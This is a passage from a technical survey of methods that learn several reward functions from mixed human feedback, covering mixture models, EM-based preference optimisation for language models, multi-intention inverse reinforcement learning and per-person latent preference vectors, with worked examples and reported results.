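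Sampling is harder with a mixture because the posterior has several separate peaks. Swapping the names of mode 1 and mode 2, along with their shares, changes none of the probabilities, so every good fit has an equally good counterpart with the names swapped. A single long chain of steps can get stuck near one peak. Myers and colleagues therefore run 100 short chains of 200 steps and keep only the last setting from each, which spreads the samples more evenly across the peaks. They mention the posterior mean as a possible final estimate, but averaging samples from peaks that differ only in the names would blend the modes together. Their experiments use the most likely setting instead.

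### Choosing which trajectories to show

Ranking six videos takes a person some time, so the choice of videos matters. Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable even with one reward and simple comparisons. Myers and colleagues choose one question at a time by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues did for a single reward. The score is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew every reward and mixing coefficient. In a mixture, the remaining uncertainty includes which mode the answer will come from. Once the learner knows both modes well, a question on which they differ sharply mostly reveals which mode produced the answer, so its score falls.

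To estimate the gain, the program simulates one ranking from each of its 100 posterior samples and checks how well the other samples would have predicted it. With 1,000 trajectories there are more than a quadrillion sets of six, so the program uses simulated annealing to search for a good one. It replaces one trajectory at a time and sometimes accepts a worse set, but less often as the search goes on. The final set may not be the best one available. Myers and colleagues also acknowledge that, in contrived cases, choosing questions one at a time can do much worse than the best series of questions.

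### Simulated experts and real people

The simulations used two tasks. For LunarLander, the researchers trained agents on ten random rewards and recorded 1,000 trajectories. The banana task had 351 recorded trajectories of the Fetch robot. Each simulated dataset had two modes, and each ranking covered six trajectories.

The first test compared a model that learns one reward with a model that learns two. For 100 random pairs of reward functions, simulated experts answered 15 randomly chosen queries. The error in the two-reward model's weights fell as it received more rankings. The single-reward model's median error stayed roughly constant, and its average error grew erratically because some pairs of rewards were far apart and the model learned neither.

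The second test compared ways of choosing queries, with 75 new pairs. To predict new rankings as well as random queries did by the end, information gain needed about 35% less data in LunarLander and 25% less in the banana task. Compared with volume removal, an earlier method that can favour nearly identical options, it needed about 60% and 25% less data. Information gain also significantly reduced the error in the weights in LunarLander, but not in the banana task, where the small set of trajectories may have made learning easy for every method. In LunarLander, agents trained on the learned rewards also did better under the true rewards when information gain chose the queries.

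In two later online user studies, each participant or pair answered 15 ranking queries chosen by information gain, 15 chosen at random and 10 more for evaluation.

In the LunarLander study, 24 people saw one of two instructions before each ranking: to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. One instruction appeared 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the learner had no access to the instructions. Choosing queries by information gain matched the final performance of random querying after 9 or 10 queries, about 35% fewer. The study shows that the method can separate two hidden tasks, but it doesn't test differences in taste, because the researchers assigned the modes.

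The banana study comes closer to the problem of differing populations. It had 26 people in 13 pairs, and the researchers stressed that there was no correct shelf. For each query, the program picked one member of the pair to answer, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Learning was faster early on with information gain, but the two ways of querying ended with similar results, and the saving was only about 10%.

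Neither saving shows that people needed a mixture, since both querying methods fitted one. An appendix compares the mixture with a single reward on the same human data. The single reward is a weak baseline because its weights are the sum of the features of every top-ranked trajectory, scaled to a fixed length, which ignores the rest of each ranking. On LunarLander, the mixture gave new rankings an average log-likelihood of −5.91, against −8.23 for the single reward. Treating all 720 possible orders as equally likely would score −6.58, so the single reward did worse than guessing. On the banana task, the only study with real differences in taste, the scores were −4.70 and −5.21. That difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.11$), so the study is inconclusive on the main claim.

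Myers and colleagues also tried a harder synthetic case, with five modes and six items per ranking. Information gain clearly outperformed the alternatives, although the theorem they rely on guarantees recovery of only two modes from rankings of that length. They then varied the number of modes the learner assumed. When the true number was five, models with five or seven modes predicted best, a model with three did almost as well, and only the single-mode model was significantly worse. They measured predictions because three or seven learned rewards can't be matched one to one with five true ones. Extra modes seem to do little harm to prediction, but the test doesn't show that a learner could work out the number of modes. That number must be set in advance, and Myers and colleagues suggest trying several values.

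### From sampling to expectation-maximization

Sampling works for a few dozen weights. A language model has hundreds of millions of parameters or more, so most mixture methods for language models use expectation-maximization (EM), which improves a single estimate in repeated rounds. The first half of a round, the E-step, computes each mode's responsibility for each item. This is the probability that the mode produced the item, given the current estimates:

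$$\gamma_{i,m}=\frac{\alpha_{s,m}\,P(d_i\mid r_m)}{\sum_{l}\alpha_{s,l}\,P(d_i\mid r_l)},$$

where $s$ is the source of item $i$. In the second half, the M-step, the learner refits each reward to all the data, with each item weighted by that mode's responsibility for it. It also resets $\alpha_{s,m}$ to the average responsibility of mode $m$ within source $s$. Then the next round begins.

Suppose the estimates in the running example are already correct, and someone ranks $x\succ z\succ y$. If the ranking comes from source A, where 80% of people are in mode 1, mode 1's responsibility is 98.7%. If it comes from source B, where the share is 30%, the responsibility is 88.7%. For a single vote for $x$ over $y$, the responsibilities are lower, at 96.7% in A and 76.0% in B. Knowing the source therefore helps the learner interpret an answer, especially a short one. A learner that merged equal amounts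 of data from A and B and used one set of mixing coefficients would give mode 1 a responsibility of 90.0% for the single vote from either source, which is too low for A and too high for B. The EM methods for language models described below use one set of mixing coefficients for the whole dataset.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines EM with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The algorithm, EM-DPO, starts with $K$ copies of a language model and gives each an equal share. A copy's implied reward for a response depends on how much more likely the trained copy is to write it than the original model was. In the M-step, each copy trains on everyone's answers, weighted by responsibility. EM-DPO produces one language model per type, and a second algorithm can combine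 them into a single policy.

EM-DPO computes responsibilities for each annotator rather than each answer, by multiplying the probabilities of all the annotator's answers. In source B, one vote for $x$ over $y$ gives mode 1 a probability of 76.0%, and a second such vote from the same person raises it to 95.9%. The method needs data that record which answers came from the same person, and each person must keep one type throughout, which the timid driver in a hurry does not.

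Chidambaram and colleagues also assume that a person's type is unrelated to the prompts they see. This assumption is reasonable when one company assigns prompts at random. Merging sources can violate it, because a dataset from programmers will differ from other datasets in its prompts as well as its people.

A cruder kind of EM assigns each person entirely to the cluster that best fits their answers. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes such a version, adapted from MaxMin-RLHF. The shortcut is harmless when everyone has answered many questions. With one comparison of $x$ and $y$ per person, it would put 72.8% of source A in mode 1 (the true share is 80%) and 34.8% of source B (the true share is 30%), making the two populations look more alike than they are. Fractional responsibilities avoid this error when the rewards are right, because their average then equals the true share.

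EM can also converge to a poor solution. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) trains another mixture form of DPO with variational EM, which uses an approximate distribution over the modes. It shows that, under some smoothness and boundedness conditions, training approaches a point where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the objective. A different starting point could still lead to a better fit.

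### Mixing weights that depend on the prompt

*MiCRo* keeps the mixture of Bradley-Terry rewards but minimises its negative log-likelihood directly instead of using EM. It freezes an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters and adds several small output layers called heads, each of which acts as one mode's reward. A small network called a router assigns each head a weight based on the prompt.

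The prompt can partly stand in for the source, since a router could learn that coding prompts tend to come with programmers' preferences. The prompt doesn't help when two populations answer the same prompts. Training also includes a penalty that pushes the router's weights toward equality, so that no head receives most of the weight. This makes the weights unreliable estimates of how many people share each mode's preferences, particularly when a mode is rare.

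A second stage adapts the router to a stated context, such as an instruction that the user wants a simple explanation. It uses the Hedge algorithm, which treats each head as an expert and multiplies its weight by $e^{-L/\tau}$, where $L$ is the head's loss on an example and $\tau$ controls the step size. With $\tau=1$, this multiplies each weight by the probability the head gave to the recorded choice, as the E-step does. The router then trains to reproduce the new weights. About 50 examples per attribute were enough for most of the gain.

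The researchers trained the heads on HelpSteer2 and RPR, two datasets in which people rated responses on several attributes, such as correctness, verbosity or humour. They turned each attribute's ratings into pairs and merged the pairs without labels. They then removed every training pair on which all the attributes agreed, so the training data contained more disagreement than usual.

On RPR, the full method predicted 82.2% of choices correctly, compared with 65.9% for a single reward and 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights. On HelpSteer2, the scores were 78.3%, 76.3% and 76.0%, in the same order. When the researchers instead trained the heads on Preference 700K, the large open mixture of datasets, and tested them on RPR, the scores were 81.1%, 80.0% and 79.0%, so the full method's lead over the single reward fell from 16 points to about one. Much of the advantage on RPR may therefore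 come from how the researchers built the RPR training set, and a mixture may help less on ordinary merged data.

Another drawback of the unlabelled heads is that one of them may learn a malicious preference. The researchers recommend testing each head on safety datasets and masking any that scores harmful responses highly.

### Longer rankings for language models

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Plackett-Luce mixtures from the banana study to language models. It uses one shared base model and gives each cluster an adapter, which is a small set of extra trainable parameters. For four clusters, the adapters add 13.5% to the base model's parameter count.

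Their first step is to lengthen the rankings, because short ones can leave the clusters undetermined. The base model writes extra responses to each prompt, and the method places them below all the responses in the dataset, without ordering them among themselves. If $G$ is the set of extra responses, the probability of a ranking in cluster $m$ becomes

$$P(a_1\succ\dots\succ a_K\succ G\mid r_m)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_m(a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}e^{r_m(a_k)}+\sum_{g\in G}e^{r_m(g)}}.$$

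Li and colleagues used reward models trained on each scoring criterion to check whether the generated responses belonged in last place. More than 81% of them scored below the existing responses, and none ranked in the top two. But a rule puts the generated responses last regardless of who gave the ranking, so their position adds no information about that person.

The method then repeats four operations:

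1. Estimate the probability of every lengthened ranking under each cluster's current adapter.
2. Compute each cluster's responsibility for each ranking, as in the E-step above.
3. Set each cluster's mixing coefficient to its average responsibility.
4. Train each adapter on all the rankings, weighted by responsibility.

The expensive part is scoring every response with every adapter. With 12 clusters and 26 responses, each prompt needs 312 scores. Li and colleagues compute exact scores for only a few randomly chosen responses, called anchors, and estimate the rest. If $h(b)$ is the numerical representation of response $b$ at the model's input, an anchor $a$ gives the estimate

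$$r_m(b)\approx r_m(a)+\nabla_h r_m(a)^\top\big[h(b)-h(a)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla_h r_m(a)$ measures how the score changes as the input changes, so the formula extends a straight line from the anchor to $b$. The method averages the estimates from all the anchors. With six anchors, the example needs 72 exact scores instead of 312. The gradient updates that train the adapters use only these exact scores.

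The paper reports an approximation error below 5% for models with up to 34 billion parameters, but this is a squared relative error. For the most distant responses in the main test, it reached 4.8%, which corresponds to a typical error of about 22% of the score. The approximation has little effect on the final results. Using exact scores throughout raises ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback, one of the two main datasets, from 75.0% to 75.6%.

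UltraFeedback contains rankings of four responses per prompt on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Li and colleagues treated the four criteria as clusters and hid which criterion each ranking came from. They kept only prompts on which the criteria gave different rankings, leaving 3,612 training rankings. From PERSONA, which contains comparisons for constructed user profiles, they chose 12 profiles that differ in age, sex and race, with 1,905 training comparisons. The criteria and profiles are known, so the clusters can be checked against them, but neither dataset tests whether the method can find groups in a population of real people.

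Clustering accuracy is the share of test rankings that the method assigns to the right cluster, under the most favourable matching of learned clusters to true ones. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the method orders correctly. The pairwise mixtures are MiCRo, MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO, and the single-reward methods are DPO and its extension LiPO. All use the same 0.6-billion-parameter base model.

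| Accuracy (%) | Random guess | Single-reward methods | Pairwise mixtures | MoPLEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, UltraFeedback | 25 | – | 26.6–27.2 | 70.9 |
| Clustering, PERSONA | 8.3 | – | 18.3–19.6 | 57.1 |
| Ranking, UltraFeedback | 50 | 58.2–63.3 | 57.7–60.6 | 75.0 |
| Ranking, PERSONA | 50 | 57.1–57.7 | 49.6–53.2 | 76.4 |

The headline improvement of 43.7% in clustering is the gap in percentage points between MoPLEx and the best pairwise mixture on UltraFeedback, where the pairwise mixtures barely beat chance. On PERSONA, the pairwise mixtures also rank responses worse than plain DPO does, so a mixture that finds the wrong clusters can be worse than having no clusters. MoPLEx does worse than the two single-reward methods on truthfulness, where it orders 70.5% of pairs correctly and they reach 72.2% and 74.5%.

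The PERSONA clustering accuracy is puzzlingly high. A comparison has two possible answers, so on any given prompt a method can assign people to at most two of the 12 profiles. If the prompts and responses contained no clues about the profile, even a perfect method would be right only about one time in six. Matching clusters to profiles afterwards could raise that ceiling a little, but not to 57.1%. The texts probably contain many clues about the profile, and ordinary preference data may contain fewer.

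Li and colleagues also removed one component at a time and measured ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback. Accuracy fell most, from 75.0% to 65.5%, when they replaced the mixture with a single Plackett-Luce model. It was 70.7% without the generated responses and 71.6% when they broke the rankings into pairs. These last two versions still beat the existing pairwise mixtures by at least 10 points, so neither longer rankings nor the Plackett-Luce model alone accounts for the whole advantage.

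On PERSONA, accuracy depended heavily on the settings. It rose from 65.2% with four clusters to 76.4% with 12, and hardly changed with 16. Lengthening the rankings from 12 responses per prompt to 26, of which 24 are generated, raised it from 59.6% to 76.4%. Increasing the anchors from two to six raised it from 63.8% to 76.4%.

A final test on UltraFeedback evaluated the fine-tuned models' responses. A reward model trained on each cluster's true rankings compared these responses with the top-ranked response in the dataset. MoPLEx won 58% of the comparisons on average, 4.3 points more than the pairwise mixtures and 7 points more than the single-reward methods. These leads are much smaller than its lead of more than 40 points in clustering.

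## Joining demonstrations and comparisons in one mixture

Long rankings help a learner separate the modes but take up people's time, and the theory that Myers and colleagues rely on calls for longer rankings as the number of modes grows. At the end of their paper, they therefore propose adding demonstrations to the rankings. A learner could pretrain on the demonstrations and then ask people for fewer answers.

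The proposal is one sentence long, and Bıyık does not develop it when he discusses limitations in his dissertation. He discusses the unknown number of modes instead, and warns that trying several values would prevent the robot from choosing its questions actively, because active questioning needs a fixed number of modes.

Baur and colleagues fit a single shared reward to several kinds of feedback. The mixtures in the previous section learn several rewards, but from comparisons or rankings alone, and the methods described next learn several rewards from demonstrations alone. None of these methods learns several modes from more than one kind of feedback. Their parts can be combined into a joint model, but the experiments below test only the parts.

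### Several intentions from demonstrations alone

The literature on demonstrations usually calls a mode an intention. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) assume that each trajectory is unlabelled and comes from one of $K$ intentions, each with its own reward function.

Their response model applies a softmax at every step instead of once to the whole trajectory. In state $s$, a person with intention $m$ takes action $a$ with probability

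$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_m(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_m(s,a')}},$$

where $Q_m(s,a)$ is the long-run reward they can expect after taking that action. EM then works as it does for rankings, with the product of these probabilities along a trajectory as the trajectory's likelihood. The M-step is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with weights on the data, so existing methods for a single reward can do the work.

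Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this on a small grid with puddles. Five trajectories came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from an expert who ignored them. The learner could use five clusters, but it found only two distinct behaviours, and the other three clusters were duplicates. Some trajectories could have come from either expert. After one round of EM, the learner gave one of these a 30% chance of coming from the expert who avoided puddles.

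In a second test, one person drove a simulated car in four styles, including avoiding collisions without minding going off the road, and deliberately hitting every car. Given a new trajectory, the learner computed the probability of each cluster and maximised the average of the clusters' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. It did better than both a learner that pooled all the trajectories and one that ignored the old data. In the running example, the same rule would choose $x$ if the probability that the person was in mode 1 was above 60%, $y$ if it was below 40%, and the compromise $z$ in between.

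Computing $Q_m$ requires a model of how the environment responds to each action. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) avoid this requirement in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*. If a person already behaves optimally, no small change in their behaviour can raise their expected reward. The learner fits a policy to each person's demonstrations and estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the long-run total of each feature. It then looks for reward weights under which these effects cancel out. The likelihood penalises imperfect cancellation less where the estimates are uncertain. Ramponi and colleagues also assume that the learner knows who gave each demonstration, so their E-step assigns people to intentions, whereas Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assign individual trajectories.

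Both EM methods need the number of intentions in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed this requirement with a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of clusters. A trajectory joins an existing cluster with prior probability proportional to the number of trajectories already there, and starts a new cluster with prior probability proportional to a fixed constant. A sampling algorithm combines the prior with the likelihood of the demonstrations, and alternates between reassigning trajectories and adjusting rewards.

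They compared the methods on a simulated highway with three drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third drove more slowly and preferred to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The loss in the table is the value a driver would lose, measured by their own true reward, if a car followed the best policy for the learned reward. The figures are averages over ten datasets, with standard errors.

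| Method | Loss | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – |
| EM, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.2 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.3 |

EM did worst when it was given exactly the right number of clusters, because it often merged drivers who wanted different things. Extra clusters helped a lot. The best mixture improved on separate rewards only from 0.52 to 0.35, while a badly fitted mixture was worse than separate rewards by a much larger margin in this test.

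A learner can also imitate the different behaviours directly, without learning rewards. In *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) train one network to distinguish a policy's actions from demonstrated ones, and train the policy to produce actions that this network misclassifies as demonstrated. The policy receives a randomly drawn intention as an extra input. To keep the policy from ignoring that input and always behaving the same way, training adds a bonus when another network can infer the intention from the policy's actions. The intention can be categorical or continuous, and the continuous version needs no preset number of modes.

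This approach is less useful for joining sources. It fixes the distribution of intentions in advance, so it doesn't estimate how common each behaviour is. It also produces a policy instead of a reward for each mode, so it can't directly predict how someone in a given mode would answer a comparison.

### The joint model

Suppose source A in the running example supplies comparisons and source B supplies demonstrations. The two sources share the reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$, but each has its own mixing coefficients. The E-step from the previous section still applies, but each item's probability now comes from its source's response model, which is Bradley-Terry for A and a softmax over $x$, $y$ and $z$ for B.

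With the true rewards and shares, the E-step gives these results. The second row is for the hypothetical case where source B supplies a comparison instead.

| Item | Probability in mode 1 | Probability in mode 2 | Share of mode 1 in the source | Responsibility of mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: picks $x$ over $y$ | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.8 | 0.967 |
| B: picks $x$ over $y$ | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.3 | 0.760 |
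| B: demonstrates $x$ | 0.631 | 0.085 | 0.3 | 0.760 |
| B: demonstrates $z$ | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.3 | 0.300 |

The comparison and the demonstration of $x$ from source B give the same responsibility because each is $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely in mode 1 as in mode 2. These ratios are equal because the example is symmetric. With other rewards, the two kinds of feedback would usually favor a mode to different degrees.

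A demonstration of $z$ gives no information about the mode, so the responsibility stays at the source's share of 30%. *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations* reports that existing methods fail to learn the underlying rewards when several intentions share some of the demonstrations. In the joint model, a comparison can help where a demonstration is ambiguous. Someone who takes a dry path across the puddle grid may want to avoid puddles or may have missed them by chance. Asking that person to compare a wet path with a dry one of the same length would help show which.

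The M-step updates each source's mixing coefficients separately, as before. It then chooses each reward function to maximise the log-likelihood of all the data, weighted by the responsibilities $\gamma_{i,m}$:

$$\sum_s\sum_{i\in D_s}\gamma_{i,m}\,\log P_s(d_i\mid r_m,\beta_s,C_i).$$

This sum covers all the sources, so every source helps to fit the same $r_m$. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_m(\xi)=\omega_m^\top\Phi(\xi)$, and each item is a single softmax choice, the gradient is

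$$\sum_s\beta_s\sum_{i\in D_s}\gamma_{i,m}\Big(\Phi(\text{chosen option})-\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi\mid r_m,\beta_s,C_i\big]\Big).$$

Each item moves the weights toward the features of the option the person chose and away from the expected features under the model. This expectation averages over two options for a comparison and over every trajectory the person could have produced for a demonstration, so demonstrations take much more computation to fit. A ranking contributes one such update for each pick.

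Suppose the learner has the right rewards and unlimited data, but starts by assuming that half of each population is in mode 1. After one round of EM, it estimates that mode 1 makes up 67.4% of source A and 41.7% of source B. After two rounds, the estimates are 74.3% and 36.9%, and they continue toward the true values of 80% and 30%. The estimate for source B converges more slowly, partly because EM divides that source's demonstrations of $z$ between the modes in the proportions it currently estimates.

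In practice the learner must find the rewards at the same time, and each source can then cover gaps in the other. If people in source A only ever compare $x$ with $y$, their answers contain no evidence about $z$, and all the evidence about it comes from the demonstrations in B. (Whether source labels and such short answers are enough to recover both modes is a separate question.)

In this model, pretraining means running EM on the demonstrations before asking anyone for rankings or comparisons. The learner should carry over the rewards but not the shares, because the people who give demonstrations may differ from those who later answer questions.

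### Matching modes from separate fits

Sometimes an engineer cannot fit one mixture to both sources, perhaps because the data owners will share only their fitted models. The engineer then has to work out which modes in the two models correspond. They can't be matched by number, because each fit numbers its modes arbitrarily.

Pairing the modes by size fails in the running example. The largest mode is mode 1 in source A and mode 2 in source B, so this rule would join people with opposite preferences. The engineer has to compare the rewards themselves. The data don't determine a reward's level or scale, so the raw numbers from two fits can differ even when they describe the same preferences. One solution is to measure how much value a person with one reward would lose if a system followed the best policy for the other.

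Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, use this loss to compare a learned set of rewards with the true set, even if the sets differ in size. Let $e_{jk}$ be the loss from replacing true reward $j$ with learned reward $k$, and let $\rho_j$ and $\hat\rho_k$ be their shares. The method splits each share into parts and pairs the parts as cheaply as possible:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\sum_{j,k}w_{jk}\,e_{jk}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_k w_{jk}=\rho_j,\quad \sum_j w_{jk}=\hat\rho_k.$$

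Standard network-flow algorithms solve this problem efficiently. The result is 0 only if the method can pair all the shares without losing value.

The formula suits Snoswell and colleagues' purpose, but not matching sources with different populations. Sources A and B have identical modes, so a good match should have a total loss of zero. But mode 1 has a share of 80% in A and only 30% in B, so the constraints pair the remaining 50% from A's mode 1 with B's mode 2. The loss between those two modes is 2, so the total is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The formula therefore counts a difference between populations as a difference between rewards. An engineer who wants to match the modes should ignore the shares, pair the modes one to one by their losses alone, and leave a mode unmatched if every available partner is a poor fit.

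Fitting all the sources together avoids this problem, because $r_1$ is the same function in each source from the beginning. The engineer still needs to match the modes if they initialize the joint fit from separate fits.

### Missing modes and unequal sources

A mode may appear in only one source, in which case its mixing coefficient in the joint model can be zero for the others. But EM can never move a coefficient away from zero, because the E-step multiplies by it. Every coefficient should therefore start above zero and shrink only if the data support a smaller value.

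Comparisons also add no information about a mode that appears only in the demonstrations, so any gaps the demonstrations leave will remain. The design in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) could reduce this problem. One neural network computes reward features for all the intentions, and each intention has its own smaller model that turns those features into a reward. A rare mode could then use features learned mostly from other people's data. The method also estimates the number of intentions, using a prior closely related to Choi and Kim's.

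Sources usually differ in size too. Suppose source A has 10,000 comparisons and source B has 500 demonstrations. If mode 2 makes up 20% of A and 70% of B, it accounts for 2,000 items in A and 350 in B. Source A therefore supplies about 85% of the items from mode 2, even though most of its population is in mode 1.

This is not a problem if the response models are right, because the extra comparisons are real evidence about $r_2$ and source B keeps its own mixing coefficients. But if the comparison model is wrong, its errors affect the rewards that the learner uses to interpret the demonstrations. A limit on the number of modes can also worsen the fit to the smaller source. If another mode accounts for 50 of the 500 demonstrations and appears nowhere else, EM may get a higher likelihood by using the spare mode to describe a minor variation among the 10,000 comparisons.

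The number of items from a source can be a misleading measure of its influence. With a softmax at every step, a 40-step demonstration counts as 40 choices. If each action is only 1.2 times as likely in mode 1 as in mode 2, the whole trajectory favours mode 1 by about 1,470 to 1. A comparison with a reward gap of 2 favours mode 1 by only 7.4 to 1. A few long demonstrations can therefore outweigh many comparisons, and a small error in the step-by-step model can make the learner almost certain of the wrong mode.

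An engineer can multiply each source's log-likelihood by a weight to limit its influence. But the weighted sum is no longer the log-likelihood of the data, so the engineer cannot choose the weights by maximum likelihood.

### Poor solutions that fit well

The highway results show how badly EM can do from an unlucky start. For example, if all the modes start with identical rewards, each item's responsibilities equal the mixing coefficients, so the M-step gives every mode the same new reward. EM then ends up at the best pooled reward it can find and never separates the modes.

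Random starting points avoid this case, but even many restarts may not be enough. Choi and Kim collected 12 trajectories from four players of the game *Mario Bros*, including one who collected coins but avoided killing enemies and another who killed enemies but avoided collecting coins. They restarted EM 100 times, but with at most four clusters it still put trajectories from three of the players in one cluster. The Dirichlet process method put one trajectory from a coin collector in the wrong player's cluster and split the enemy killer's trajectories between two clusters.

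Snoswell and colleagues propose a better starting point for EM. Their learner first clusters the demonstrations by their features with a standard algorithm. It then estimates each mode's share from the size of its group, fits a reward to that group, and refines the result with EM. They compared this with random starts on 100 simulated grid worlds, each with three intentions and 100 demonstrations. A clustering error of 0 means perfect agreement with the true groups, and 1 means no better than chance.

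| Start | Rounds of EM | Negative log-likelihood on new data | Clustering error | Loss from the learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clustered by features | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels supplied | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The clustered start did about as well as having the true labels. The random start had almost the same likelihood (the difference was well within the error bars), but its clusters and rewards were much worse. So choosing the restart with the highest likelihood is an unreliable way to find the right modes.

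This result gives Myers and colleagues' proposal a benefit beyond saving people's time. A single comparison contains too little information to sort people into groups, but a demonstration has many features, so clustering the demonstrations could give the joint model its starting rewards. The comparisons could then be used to check the solution, because two solutions that explain the demonstrations equally well may predict different answers to a comparison. No experiment has yet shown how well this works in a joint mixture.

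Starting EM from clusters will work less well if the modes overlap. Snoswell and colleagues also studied taxi routes in Porto, where the drivers' styles do not form clear groups. Clustering followed by a full reward fit still reduced the number of EM rounds from 3.3 with a random start to 1.2. Using each group's average features as its reward weights instead takes less computation, but it needed 4.2 rounds.

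### One person's items

The E-step for the joint model treats every item as if a new person had supplied it. If the data record who gave each item, the learner can instead compute one responsibility per person, as Chidambaram and colleagues do for comparisons and Ramponi and colleagues do for demonstrations. The joint model can extend this across kinds of feedback. For a person $p$ from population $g$, the responsibility becomes

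$$\gamma_{p,m}\;\propto\;\alpha_{g,m}\prod_{i\in p}P_{s(i)}(d_i\mid r_m,\beta_{s(i)},C_i),$$

where $s(i)$ is the source of item $i$. The mixing coefficient now belongs to the population the person came from, since the same person may contribute to several sources.

Suppose someone from source B's population demonstrates $z$ and then picks $x$ over $y$. If the learner treats the two items separately, the demonstration has a 30% chance of coming from mode 1, so it mostly affects the estimate of mode 2's reward. If the learner links them, both have a 76.0% chance of coming from mode 1, and the demonstration mostly affects the estimate of mode 1's reward. The demonstration doesn't help identify the person's mode, but linking it to the comparison can help the learner estimate how much that mode values $z$.

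Ignoring who supplied each item also makes the learner overconfident about the population. Suppose ten people each supply 50 items, and the items reveal each person's mode clearly. If the true share of mode 1 is 30%, treating the 500 items as independent gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The correct figure, based on ten people, is about 14 points.

Linking a person's items is a mistake if the person's reward changes, as it does for the timid driver in a hurry. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) infers a sequence of reward functions within each trajectory, so a person can switch intention partway through. A joint model could use a unit between a person and part of a trajectory, such as all the items from one session, if people tend to keep the same reward within a session but not between sessions.

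## Rewards that vary by person or form a distribution

A finite mixture puts each person, or each answer, in one of a few types, but many differences between people are a matter of degree. Suppose someone in the running example gives a weight $w$ to the concerns of mode 1 and $1-w$ to those of mode 2. Their reward is then $2w$ for $x$, $2(1-w)$ for $y$ and 1.2 for $z$. They like $x$ best if $w$ is above 0.6, $y$ if it is below 0.4, and the compromise $z$ in between. A mixture of the two original modes contains nobody who likes $z$ best.

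More data can make this error worse. A person with $w=0.5$ picks $x$ over $y$ half the time, but a two-mode learner treats even a small imbalance in those choices as strong evidence. If the learner starts at 50–50 and sees 20 such comparisons, it has an 82% chance of assigning at least 98% probability to one extreme.

The engineer could add a third mode for people who like the compromise, but there is no obvious point at which to stop adding modes, because five possible places for a bowl can be ranked in 120 different ways. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

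### Turning a few answers into a vector

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) replace the list of types with a vector of numbers for each person. The vector is latent, meaning no dataset records it. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), trains two neural networks together.

The first network, the encoder, reads a few comparisons $D_p$ from one person $p$. It summarises each comparison, combines the summaries, and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the latent vector $u$. The program draws a $u$ from this normal distribution and passes it to the second network, which computes a reward $r(a,u)$ for any option $a$. A Bradley-Terry model then predicts another of the same person's answers. If the person preferred $a$ to $b$, training adjusts both networks to increase

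$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim q(u\mid D_p)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(a,u)-r(b,u)\big)\big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u\mid D_p)\,\|\,p(u)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(u)$ is a prior. The first term favours vectors that predict the person's answers. The second term, weighted by $\eta$, penalises $q$ more the further it moves from the prior, which keeps $q$ broad when the answers contain little information. The system can handle a new person without further training by running the encoder on their answers.

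Reward scale causes trouble when a system has to optimise these rewards for many people. If simulated people never make mistakes, larger reward gaps always fit their answers slightly better, so the size of the learned gaps depends on accidents of training. One person's rewards may then be many times larger than another's. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the person prefers the option to others from the dataset:

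$$\tilde r(a,u)=\mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma\big(r(a,u)-r(b,u)\big)\big].$$

This number always lies between 0 and 1. It is a Borda count for one person, so it keeps that person's ranking of the options without merging it with anyone else's. It also discards most of the information about how strong the person's preferences are. Multiplying every mode 1 reward by ten widens the gap between $x$ and $y$ from 2 to 20, but the rescaled gap only from 0.61 to 1.00.

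Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with simulated people on four control tasks. The people differed in which of two goals they wanted an agent to reach in a maze, which of two places a robot arm should put a box, which of five places a household robot should put a bowl, and whether kitchen objects should be sorted by material or by function. With a single reward for everyone, the maze agent headed for the wrong place. With VPL, it did about as well as an agent that received each person's true goal. VPL also outperformed the baselines in a maze with ten goals and in a bowl task with 100 simulated people. Choosing questions by information gain halved the number of answers VPL needed. An appendix reports a larger reduction, with about two chosen questions matching eight random ones.

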